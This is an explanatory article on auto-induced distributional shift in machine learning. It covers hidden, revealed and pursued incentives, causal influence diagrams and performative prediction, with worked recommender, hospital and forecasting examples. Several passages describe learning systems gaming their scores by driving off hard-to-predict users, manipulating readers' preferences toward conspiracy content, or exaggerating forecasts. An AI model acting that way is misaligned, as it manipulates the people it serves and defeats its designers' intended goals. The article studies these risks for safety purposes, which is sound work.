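# Hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift in machine learning systems

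## What it means for a learning system to shift its own inputs

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in the distribution of a machine-learning system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. The usual example is a news recommender trained to predict more accurately which articles people will click. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting, but also because its users become easier to predict. Readers with erratic tastes may have left, for instance, or those who stayed may have settled into habits that the recommendations helped to form. Designers who wanted better predictions of their existing readers would not accept this as a solution. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which introduced the term, calls this a form of cheating, because the system has changed the task it was supposed to solve.

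Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Suppose that half the readers click where the recommender predicts 90 percent of the time, and the other half only 50 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is 70 percent. If most of the second group gives up on the service and shrinks to a tenth of the audience, accuracy climbs to 86 percent, although not one prediction has improved. If everyone stays but the second group's clicks become 80 percent predictable, accuracy reaches 85 percent. In symbols, with x for the type of reader, y for the article clicked and f(x) for the article that the recommender predicts:

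accuracy = Σₓ P(x) · P(y = f(x) | x)

Training is meant to improve f, while treating the mix of readers, P(x), and the clicks of a given type of reader, P(y|x), as facts about the world that f has to match. With auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), the outputs of f change these distributions.

### How such systems learn

Engineers train most predictors by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is, such as the squared difference between a predicted and an actual value. Loss, accuracy and reward are proxies, measurable scores that stand in for what the designers want. For example, a news company may want well-informed and satisfied readers but use clicks as a proxy because it can count them.

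In supervised learning, a model is trained on examples of inputs paired with correct answers. Ideally it would have the lowest average loss over every case it could meet, but nobody has all those cases, so engineers minimise the average loss over a sample. As Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, engineers assume that each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which makes the data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Under this assumption, one draw cannot affect the next, and the distribution cannot change. A recommender violates both conditions if its suggestions today affect who logs in tomorrow.

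The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes whether increasing or decreasing each adjustable number in the model would reduce the loss on the current examples, then changes each number slightly in that direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with one example or a small batch at a time.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high cumulative reward. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the discount factor γ as a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward k steps away has weight γᵏ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0 only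 the immediate reward counts, and researchers call a learner trained this way myopic.

Two families of algorithms matter for what follows. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, runs the current policy, adds up the discounted rewards that followed, and then, in the plain reading that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, makes that course of action more likely if the sum is positive and less likely otherwise. Q-learning instead keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the cumulative reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step from s to a new state s′ with reward r, it corrects the estimate:

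Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) describes this method, known as ε-greedy selection. When γ = 0, the middle term is zero and Q(s, a) becomes a running average of the immediate rewards that have followed the action.

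### Changes in who arrives and in what they do

Distributional shift is any change in the distribution of the data over time, typically between training and use. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, which for a recommender means a change in the user base. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. The recommender's measured performance can improve as a result, even though each remaining reader may click exactly as before. If the outlet responds by publishing more such articles, it reinforces the shift.

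Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. For example, the same reader, offered the same articles, clicks differently. The 2020 paper illustrates this with the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more if one has encountered it before. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that even one exposure to a fake news story made people rate it as more accurate. Krueger and colleagues infer that exposure also raises later interest in such stories. That seems plausible, but rating a story as more accurate doesn't necessarily mean being more likely to click on it.

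Which of the two kinds a shift belongs to depends on how finely the system describes its users. If x records only age and country, and the moderate thirty-year-olds in one country leave, the data will show different clicks for the same x, as if users had changed their minds.

Neither definition mentions a cause. A crash predictor trained on summer data will do badly on snowy roads, but the predictor did not cause the snow, so this distributional shift is not ADS. A shift counts as ADS only if it would not have happened without the system's outputs. This counterfactual test can be hard to apply, because seasons, elections and rival services also affect readers while a recommender is running. The definition uses "inputs" broadly, to include both the clicks and the descriptions of readers in a recommender's training data, so a change in either counts.

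A system can cause ADS without changing any person. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) uses the term in this sense for a language model that summarises passages of a book and then summarises its own summaries, stage by stage. In each round of training, a different model wrote the summaries that the model being trained received as inputs. When the newly trained model ran the full procedure, it received its own summaries instead. These lay outside what it had trained on, and the mismatch grew towards the later and higher stages. The researchers did not measure the mismatch systematically, and they treated it as a problem for training. The model gained nothing from it, so a system can cause ADS without benefiting.

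### Shifts that help and shifts that harm

ADS is often the whole purpose of a system. A collision alert predicts an imminent crash so that the driver will brake and prevent it, which makes the prediction false. There is some evidence that real alerts work this way. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) summarises video data on about 25,000 heavy trucks from 62 carriers. Trucks with forward collision warning had 22 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and a 44 percent lower rate of rear-end crashes. Carriers that buy the equipment may differ from those that do not, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. For passenger vehicles, MITRE's *Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking Reduce Front-to-Rear Crashes by 50%* (2022) reports that front-to-rear crashes fell by about half,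 though automatic braking was partly responsible.

A working alert produces concept shift because it lowers the chance that a truck closing fast on the vehicle ahead will crash. An engineer who scored each alert by whether a crash followed would count the successful alerts as false alarms.

The standard harmful case comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods being evaluated produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients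 without asthma. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

The rule was not yet ADS, because doctors, not the model, had produced the pattern in the records. Once the model was deployed, hospitals acting on the low predicted risk would have sent asthmatics home, more of them would have died, and the relation between asthma and death would have reversed. This is why Krueger and colleagues cite it as an example of harmful ADS. Nobody observed this harm, because the researchers judged neural networks too dangerous to try on patients, even though they were the most accurate models available. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. The researchers could have repaired the asthma error, but they worried that a network might contain similar patterns that no one could read. Two decades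 later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, interpretable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and it learned the same association between asthma and low risk.

The alert and the pneumonia model would both lose accuracy through the shift they cause. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can also maintain or improve its accuracy this way. It opens with a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, the survival gap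 between the groups widens, and the model separates long from short survivors at least as well as before. An administrator who monitored only this measure of accuracy would conclude that the deployment had gone well.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In this setting, a model's performance can stay good or fall after deployment, whether the model helps patients or harms them. They also consider calibration. In a calibrated model, for example, 30 percent of the patients assigned a 30 percent risk have the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after it begins to guide treatment has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

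A rising or falling score therefore does not show whether a shift is welcome. Krueger and colleagues judge a shift by whether it serves the system's intended purpose. The collision alert changes its data in a way that serves the goal of fewer collisions, whereas a recommender that manipulates its readers works against the goal of predicting the interests they already had. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers generally want ADS. For example, they train a robot to walk so that it will encounter different states from one that keeps falling over. In supervised learning, the i.i.d. assumption rules out ADS in theory, but ADS can occur whenever the system keeps learning from data that its earlier outputs have influenced.

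### The origin of the idea and its central claim

David Krueger and his co-authors began this work in the spring of 2018. The first public version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, appeared in 2019 at a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. It used the term "hidden incentives for distributional shift"; "auto-induced" was added later. Bova (2019), announcing a reading group on the paper in Cambridge that May, gave the example of a system that predicts when a person will want coffee and has learned that coffee follows waking up. When the person tries to sleep in, the system wakes them, which makes its prediction come true. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published a longer paper on 19 September 2020.

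The idea that predictions can change what they predict predates "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift". The paper cites the pneumonia case and Shah, Blanchet and Johari, who in 2018 modelled algorithms that change their own user base and looked for ways to exploit the effect. In February 2020 another group published a theory of such feedback under the name "performative prediction". Krueger and colleagues added the question of whether training will lead a system to change its data when doing so would improve its score.

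According to Krueger and colleagues, whether a system exploits its ability to shift its own inputs depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the metric. When designers choose a metric, they specify an end, such as accurate predictions, but rarely the permitted means. Specifying the means would require them to put a value on every strategy and side effect the system might find, which Krueger and colleagues consider intractable in real settings. They see learning these values from human feedback as promising but open to the same problem, since a system trained on people's approval can also score better by making people easier to please. The choice of algorithm therefore partly determines which means the system uses, often without anyone intending it. For example, a recommender trained only on its immediate errors may not try to drive any readers away, even though losing some of them would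 raise its accuracy. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive that exists but that the learner does not pursue a hidden incentive for auto-induced distributional shift (HI-ADS).

Designing a training procedure to hide a learner's incentive to shift its own inputs can be a good choice. "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" warns against relying on this without knowing it. An engineer who replaces the training procedure to speed up learning may consider the change a technical detail, since the metric and the data source stay the same. In the paper's experiments, adding a second process that repeatedly copied the best-scoring learners was enough to make a predictor exploit its influence on later data, which it had previously ignored.

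## Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

A learning system can have an opportunity to gain from ADS without taking it. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish three meanings that the word "incentive" usually covers. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance, such as accuracy or reward. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would learn to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behaviour. The opposites are absent, hidden and eschewed.

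The task and the metric determine whether, and to what degree, an incentive is present. Whether it is revealed also depends on the training procedure. An incentive for ADS is hidden if the learner could score better by causing ADS but would not learn to do so at above-chance levels, even with infinite capacity and training.

Incentives can also be hidden or revealed in ordinary supervised learning, without ADS. Engineers test a model on examples they kept out of its training. A model fitted to those examples would score higher, so an incentive to fit them is present, but it stays hidden because training never uses those examples. An engineer who tries a thousand models and keeps the one that scores best on the test examples partly reveals the incentive.

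### Driving hard-to-predict readers away

In the invented recommender from the previous section, half the readers were 90 percent predictable and the other half 50 percent. An incentive to drive the second group away is present because losing most of that group would raise accuracy from 70 to 86 percent. If both groups were 70 percent predictable, losing either would not change accuracy, and the incentive would be absent.

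Driving people away usually lowers accuracy until they leave. Suppose the hard-to-predict readers click the recommender's best guesses 50 percent of the time, but leave if it keeps giving them articles that they click only 30 percent of the time. Giving them those articles lowers accuracy to 60 percent at first. Accuracy rises to 86 percent once most of these readers have left and the recommender returns to its best guesses for the rest.

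The incentive to influence which readers come back is present but hidden when a learner is myopic, meaning that it is trained only on whether the current reader clicks. A 50 percent chance of a click is better than a 30 percent chance, so it learns to show its best guess. A larger model or more data will not change this as long as training uses only that comparison, because the learner never receives information about who comes back.

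Now suppose the company runs twenty copies of the recommender, each with its own readers, and every few months replaces the least accurate copies with duplicates of the most accurate. A copy that happened to drive away its difficult readers early on would by then be 86 percent accurate, compared with 70 percent for the others, so the company would duplicate it, even if nobody there knew why it was more accurate. The incentive is revealed to this outer loop because losing those readers raises the score it uses to select copies.

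Even so, the recommenders may never pursue the incentive. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it may be too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away, or that other incentives may dominate, such as changing individual readers' interests or predicting them better. All twenty copies could also miss the strategy by chance.

### Four training settings

Krueger and colleagues compare four settings according to whether an incentive for ADS is present and whether designers want the learner to pursue it.

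| Setting | Incentive for ADS | Do designers want it pursued? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Present | Yes |
| Myopic reinforcement learning | Present | No |
| Supervised learning on i.i.d. data | Absent | Does not arise |
| Supervised learning with ADS | Present | No |

The two supervised settings can share the same loss function. They differ only in whether predictions can affect later inputs.

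The entry for myopic reinforcement learning looks odd, because such a learner gets no credit for later rewards. Elsewhere in the paper, Krueger and colleagues write that myopic learners have no incentive to cause distributional shift, since a shift can only improve future performance. The two statements are compatible only if "performance", in the definition of a present incentive, means the score over the whole run rather than the immediate score that training maximises. On that reading, sacrificing reward now can still lead to higher rewards later, but the designers have chosen a training objective that doesn't count those later rewards. Anyone who claims that an incentive is present therefore needs to say which score they mean.

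The "yes" for ordinary reinforcement learning suits a walking robot better than a system that acts on people, and Krueger and colleagues note that what is desirable depends on the context. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where "yes" would be wrong. At each step, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would initially rate the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If the system exposes him at three steps in a row and is rewarded with his rating each time, it earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, exposing him every time earns the highest total reward. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning have this kind of objective, since they add up the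 user's engagement at each moment, even as the user changes. Here the incentive is present, the training method is designed to find such long-term gains, and Bob as he was at the start would object to the result.

### Causal influence diagrams

To find out which incentives are present, an engineer has to know what the system can affect and what affects its score. A causal influence diagram shows both. Its action nodes (also called decision nodes) stand for the agent's choices, its utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise, and its chance nodes for everything else. Arrows show what influences what, and they never form a loop. An arrow into an action node shows what the agent observes before it chooses. No arrows leave a utility node.

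Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. The lecturer would also like to control illness among the students, because it affects attendance too, but the decision has no effect on illness.

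An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), used a broader idea, the value of control. This is the most that a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control some variable for them. Carey and colleagues object that this overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. Under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could achieve it. They restrict the idea to variables that the agent's decision can affect.

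*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and three co-authors, calls the restricted version an instrumental control incentive and gives a graphical criterion for it. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the action A through X to a utility node U:

A → … → X → … → U

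A diagram shows which variables influence which, but not how strongly or whether the effect is positive or negative. A diagram with the required path therefore admits the incentive, meaning that at least one choice of numbers for these effects produces it, though the actual numbers may not. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive.

The underlying definition compares two expected utilities. Let U be the utility when the agent follows an optimal policy. Let U(Xₐ) be the utility when X alone takes the value it would have had under some other action a, while the agent's real action still determines everything else. There is an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that the agent can meet and some alternative action a for which

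E[U(Xₐ)] ≠ E[U]

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in a blog post for the Causal Incentives Working Group by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the utility, the agent has the incentive.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the recommender's difficult readers leave overnight and that its utility is today's accuracy plus tomorrow's, in percentage points. Showing everyone its best guesses scores 70 + 70 = 140. Driving the difficult readers away with off-putting articles scores 60 + 86 = 146, so this is the optimal policy. If the recommender still showed the off-putting articles today, but tomorrow had the audience that its best guesses would have left it with, the total would be 60 + 70 = 130. Since 130 differs from 146, the recommender has an instrumental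 control incentive over tomorrow's audience. If both groups were equally predictable, swapping the audience would make no difference, so there would be no such incentive even though the path would still be in the diagram.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a related test for whether an agent intends to influence something, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would be content to act differently if the effect were certain to happen anyway. If the difficult readers were going to leave tonight regardless, the recommender would score higher by showing them its best guesses today, for a total of 70 + 86 = 156. By this test it intends them to leave, because that was its only reason for showing them the off-putting articles. Everitt and colleagues point out that this test leads to the same graphical condition. "Intention" in this sense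 is a fact about which policy scores best, and it doesn't require the recommender to have any thoughts about its readers.

### The recommender's diagram

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) includes a diagram of the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. At each step, the loyalty of each type of reader determines who is likely to arrive. The recommender observes the reader's type and chooses an article. The reader's preferences determine how likely a click is, and a click earns a reward of 1. The choice of article also affects the next step, because readers become more loyal when they click and more interested in whatever they are shown.

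Two routes therefore lead from today's article to tomorrow's reward. Concept shift takes this one:

article today → preferences tomorrow → click tomorrow

Covariate shift takes a longer one:

article today → loyalties tomorrow → readers who arrive tomorrow → click tomorrow

By the criterion, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over tomorrow's preferences and loyalties and over the readers who arrive tomorrow. Today's preferences affect today's click, but the diagram admits no such incentive over them because today's article comes too late to influence them.

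If the only utility node is today's click, neither route reaches it, so under the criterion there is no incentive over anything that happens tomorrow. The result therefore depends on which score the diagram uses as utility, as it did for myopic reinforcement learning. For the same recommender, using the company's annual reported accuracy can lead to the opposite conclusion from using the training loss.

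The criterion covers only one decision, but a real recommender makes many. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply it to such a system. Analysts can assume that every other decision follows a fixed policy, as the calculation above did with tomorrow's recommendations, but real policies adapt. They can also treat the whole policy as a single decision, but then they cannot tell which individual decision an incentive belongs to.

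The criterion also does not distinguish acceptable from objectionable influence. Farquhar and colleagues treat readers' preferences as a *delicate* state, one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, but they consider it proper for a recommender to build loyalty through good service. They design an objective that excludes whatever the recommender gains by influencing preferences. This objective would leave in place the incentive to drive difficult readers away, because the recommender gains from that through loyalty. Protecting against this incentive would require a different choice about which parts of the diagram are delicate, a choice they describe as a complicated ethical decision.

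### What each account can establish

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent would gain by controlling if it chose optimally. Carey and colleagues present this as an advantage because people can predict behaviour, though imperfectly, without knowing how the agent works, as long as they assume it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. But the diagram doesn't show which learning algorithms will find the optimal behaviour. If a company adds an outer loop to its recommender without changing the score, the recommender's behaviour may change completely even though the diagram stays the same. Krueger and colleagues make this point about the 2019 paper on influence diagrams, which identifies the incentives that are present but not whether a learner will act on them. Everitt and colleagues agree that the learning algorithm and limits on computation also shape behaviour.

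The graphical test also gives only a yes or no answer, so a path worth 16 points of accuracy gets the same result as one worth a thousandth of a point. The diagram is limited by its author's knowledge of the causes involved. An engineer who does not realise that recommendations affect who returns will leave out the arrow from articles to loyalties and find no incentive to drive readers away.

The criterion can miss an incentive even when every arrow is correct. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which depends on the action chosen. The action also changes the state of the world, but it does not affect the score through that state, so the single-decision criterion finds no incentive to control the state. The critic, however,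 learns to predict the actual reward, which does depend on the state, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state. The criterion fails here because it treats everything except the one decision as fixed, while the critic adapts.

Whether an incentive is "revealed" is a property of the learning algorithm, but it is difficult to observe because the definition refers to what the learner would do with sufficient capacity and training. Suppose a recommender runs for a year and drives no users away. The incentive may be hidden, or it may be revealed but not yet pursued because the model is too small, a year is too short, or the learner has not yet chanced on the behaviour. If the incentive is hidden, the company can train a larger model in the same way without bringing out the behaviour. If it is revealed but not yet pursued, a larger model may discover the behaviour. Krueger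 and colleagues' informal description of a hidden incentive, that the learner behaves as if it were not present, fits both cases, so only the exact definition distinguishes them.

Positive results are easier to interpret than negative ones. If learners trained in a certain way exploit ADS clearly more often than chance, that training procedure reveals the incentive in that environment. To make negative results informative too, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", environments so simple that they expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it. If a learner passes by not pursuing the incentive, the result shows that the incentive is hidden in that environment. Concluding that it would also be hidden in a news service with millions of readers requires a further assumption.

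Whether an incentive is hidden or revealed also depends on what counts as the learner. With the twenty recommenders, the incentive is hidden from each recommender's training but revealed to the process that selects among them. An engineer who examined only one recommender's training code would wrongly conclude that the incentive is hidden in the company's system as a whole.

### No incentive to change people, and an incentive to preserve them

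Hiding or removing a recommender's incentive to change readers' preferences does not give it an incentive to keep them the same. Krueger and colleagues think having no incentive is often better than having one to preserve preferences, because preferences also change for good reasons, such as sound arguments or new evidence, and a system should not try to prevent this.

Suppose that designers try to discourage manipulation by lowering the recommender's score whenever readers' preferences move away from where they started. Preferences now lie on a path from the article to the score, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over them. It could gain by withholding a well-argued article that would have changed readers' minds. The graphical criterion does not distinguish this from an incentive to change preferences, since both involve the same path. Rewarding accuracy alone can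 also create an incentive to keep preferences fixed. If a highly predictable reader begins to explore unfamiliar subjects, a recommender rewarded for future accuracy can gain by steering that reader back to old habits.

To illustrate what it means to have no incentive over something, Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. The short path earns a reward of 10 if the person is out of the way, and the long path earns 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained to have no incentive over the person's position takes the long path, but if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short one. It responds to the change but has no reason to cause it, prevent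 it or help the person out of the water, so its behaviour is closer to indifference than to care.

A system can also keep a user's preferences from changing when its objective gives it no reason to control them. Carroll and colleagues consider scoring every step by the user's initial preferences, which seems to remove any reason to influence later ones. If Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the best policy is to leave him alone. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, although he would return to his earlier views if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in and count it among the system's incentives for influence. By the graphical criterion, however, it is not an instrumental control incentive over Bob's preferences, because his later preferences cannot affect the reward. The system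 keeps him a conspiracy theorist as a side effect of showing him what he would originally have rated highly.

Removing a control incentive therefore protects people only if side effects are unlikely to harm them, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. People's political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, because most people encounter influences in many directions and can think critically about them. The simulated news readers' preferences are unstable and drifted even under a recommender that chose articles at random, since the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues also raise a less artificial possibility, that the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise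 them. A recommender trained only to get today's click would then radicalise its users, even though its training gives it no incentive to do so.

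## Why ordinary retraining does not exploit its effect on the data

When a distributional shift makes a model less accurate, engineers usually retrain it on recent data. If the model caused the shift, the retrained model will shift the data again. Performative prediction is the mathematical theory of this loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with the example of a bank that charges loan applicants more interest if its model gives them a high risk of default. The extra interest makes them more likely to default, so the prediction helps cause the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where an utterance such as "I apologize" is performative because saying it performs the act.

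Retraining selects the model that best fits the data at hand, without accounting for how a different model would have changed those data. A retrained model can therefore change the world a great deal without those changes being directed towards a better score.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The basic theory also assumes that the data distribution depends only on the current model, not on what came before it.

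Let R(θ, D) be the expected loss of model θ on data from the distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = R(θ, D(θ))

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower performative risk:

R(θ, D(θ)) ≤ R(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′

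It is performatively stable if no other model fits the data that θ produces better than θ does:

R(θ, D(θ)) ≤ R(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′

The two conditions differ only in the data used to judge the alternative, θ′. Optimality uses the data that θ′ would have produced, whereas stability uses the data that already exist. Engineers can check stability by deploying the model, collecting data and retraining. If they get the same model back, it is stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is much harder to certify, because that requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce.

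### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast θ, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a concert will sell out. Some readers buy tickets because they expect others to, so the concert sells out with probability

p = 0.3 + 0.5θ

A forecast of 0 leaves this probability at 30 percent, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 80 percent. The newspaper scores its forecasts by squared error, so the loss is (1 − θ)² if the concert sells out and θ² if it does not. The expected loss is

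p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²

On the right-hand side, p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the concert is. It is largest when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. The other term, (p − θ)², measures how wrong the forecast is.

For any fixed p, the best forecast is p itself. A stable forecast must therefore satisfy θ = 0.3 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 0.6. It is correct, and its expected loss is 0.24. To find the optimal forecast, replace p with 0.3 + 0.5θ in the expected loss. The squares cancel, leaving

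PR(θ) = 0.3 − 0.1θ

This keeps falling as θ rises to 1, so the optimal forecast is that the concert will certainly sell out. The true probability is then 0.8, so the forecast is wrong by 0.2, but the expected loss is only 0.20.

| Forecast θ | True probability p | Unpredictability p(1 − p) | Forecast error (p − θ)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
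| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

By exaggerating, the newspaper loses 0.04 in forecast error but gains 0.08 in predictability.

Retraining does not find this strategy. If the newspaper starts from records in which 30 percent of concerts sold out, it forecasts 0.3. After that forecast, 45 percent sell out, so the next forecast is 0.45, and the two after that are 0.525 and 0.5625. Each round halves the distance to 0.6, and the forecast never goes beyond it.

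### The part of the gradient that training leaves out

The gradient is the slope that gradient descent follows downhill. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient of the performative risk into two parts. If q(z; θ) is the probability density of an example z under D(θ), then

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇q(z; θ) dz

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on example z, and the expectation is over D(θ). The expectation is the *fitting term*: how the loss would change if the model changed while the data stayed the same. The integral is the *influence term*: how the loss would change if the model's predictions stayed the same while the data responded to the new parameters. For the concert, the formula becomes

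dPR/dθ = 2(θ − p) + (1 − 2θ) × 0.5

The fitting term, 2(θ − p), is zero when the forecast is correct. In the influence term, 1 − 2θ is the difference between the loss when the concert sells out and the loss when it does not, and 0.5 is the rate at which the forecast raises the probability of selling out. At the stable forecast of 0.6, the values are

fitting term = 2(0.6 − 0.6) = 0

influence term = (1 − 1.2) × 0.5 = −0.1

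Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.61 would therefore lower the expected loss by 0.001, entirely by changing how often concerts sell out. The influence term measures the incentive for ADS from a small change in the model.

Ordinary gradient descent computes only the fitting term because it uses recorded outcomes, which do not show what would have happened under another forecast. Training stops at 0.6, where the fitting term is zero, even though a slightly more exaggerated forecast would lower the performative risk. The incentive to exaggerate therefore exists but remains hidden during training. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) also separates the two terms, equating the fitting term with classical risk minimisation and calling the influence term the performative gradient.

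To follow the influence term, an engineer has to estimate how the data respond to the model. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) uses one method, which is to perturb the model slightly in both directions and compare the resulting distributions. For example, the newspaper could forecast 0.55 for some concerts and 0.65 for others. About 57.5 percent of the first group and 62.5 percent of the second would sell out, which gives the slope of 0.5. This method takes a lot of data. Even with a thousand concerts in each group, the standard error of that five-point difference would be about two percentage points. When the data react only gradually, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) instead estimates the response from the most recent training steps.

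Some learners can find the incentive without such a calculation. Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can be recast as reinforcement learning or as a bandit problem, in which a learner tries different actions and observes how well each one scores. A bandit learner that tried many forecasts would find that announcing 1 has the lowest average loss, even without a model of why. Making the learner myopic would not prevent this, because the newspaper scores each forecast on the same concert that the forecast affects. Selecting among learners by their scores can also reveal the incentive without estimating any gradient. Ordinary training does not reveal it because gradient descent treats the recorded outcomes as fixed.

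### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. They measure the response by ε, the farthest the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. The distance is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. In the concert example, a change of 0.1 in the forecast moves 0.05 of the probability from "not sold out" to "sold out", so ε = 0.5.

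Two properties of the loss also matter. The smoothness constant β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity constant γ is a minimum curvature, so that the loss rises at least that steeply as the model moves away from its best fit. Now compare two starting models. Their data distributions differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, and the best fits to those data differ by at most β/γ times as much again. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most

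ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, the distance keeps shrinking and retraining converges to a single stable model. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ρ = 0.5 in the concert example, which corresponds to the halving in the newspaper's successive forecasts.

Retraining can fail to converge when ρ is 1 or more. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts congestion, so that a forecast of θ makes the probability of a jam 1 − θ. An app that starts with a forecast of 0.3 finds jams 70 percent of the time and raises its forecast to 0.7. It then finds jams 30 percent of the time and returns to 0.3, so it never reaches the stable forecast of 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can cycle forever when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, however weakly the data respond to the model.

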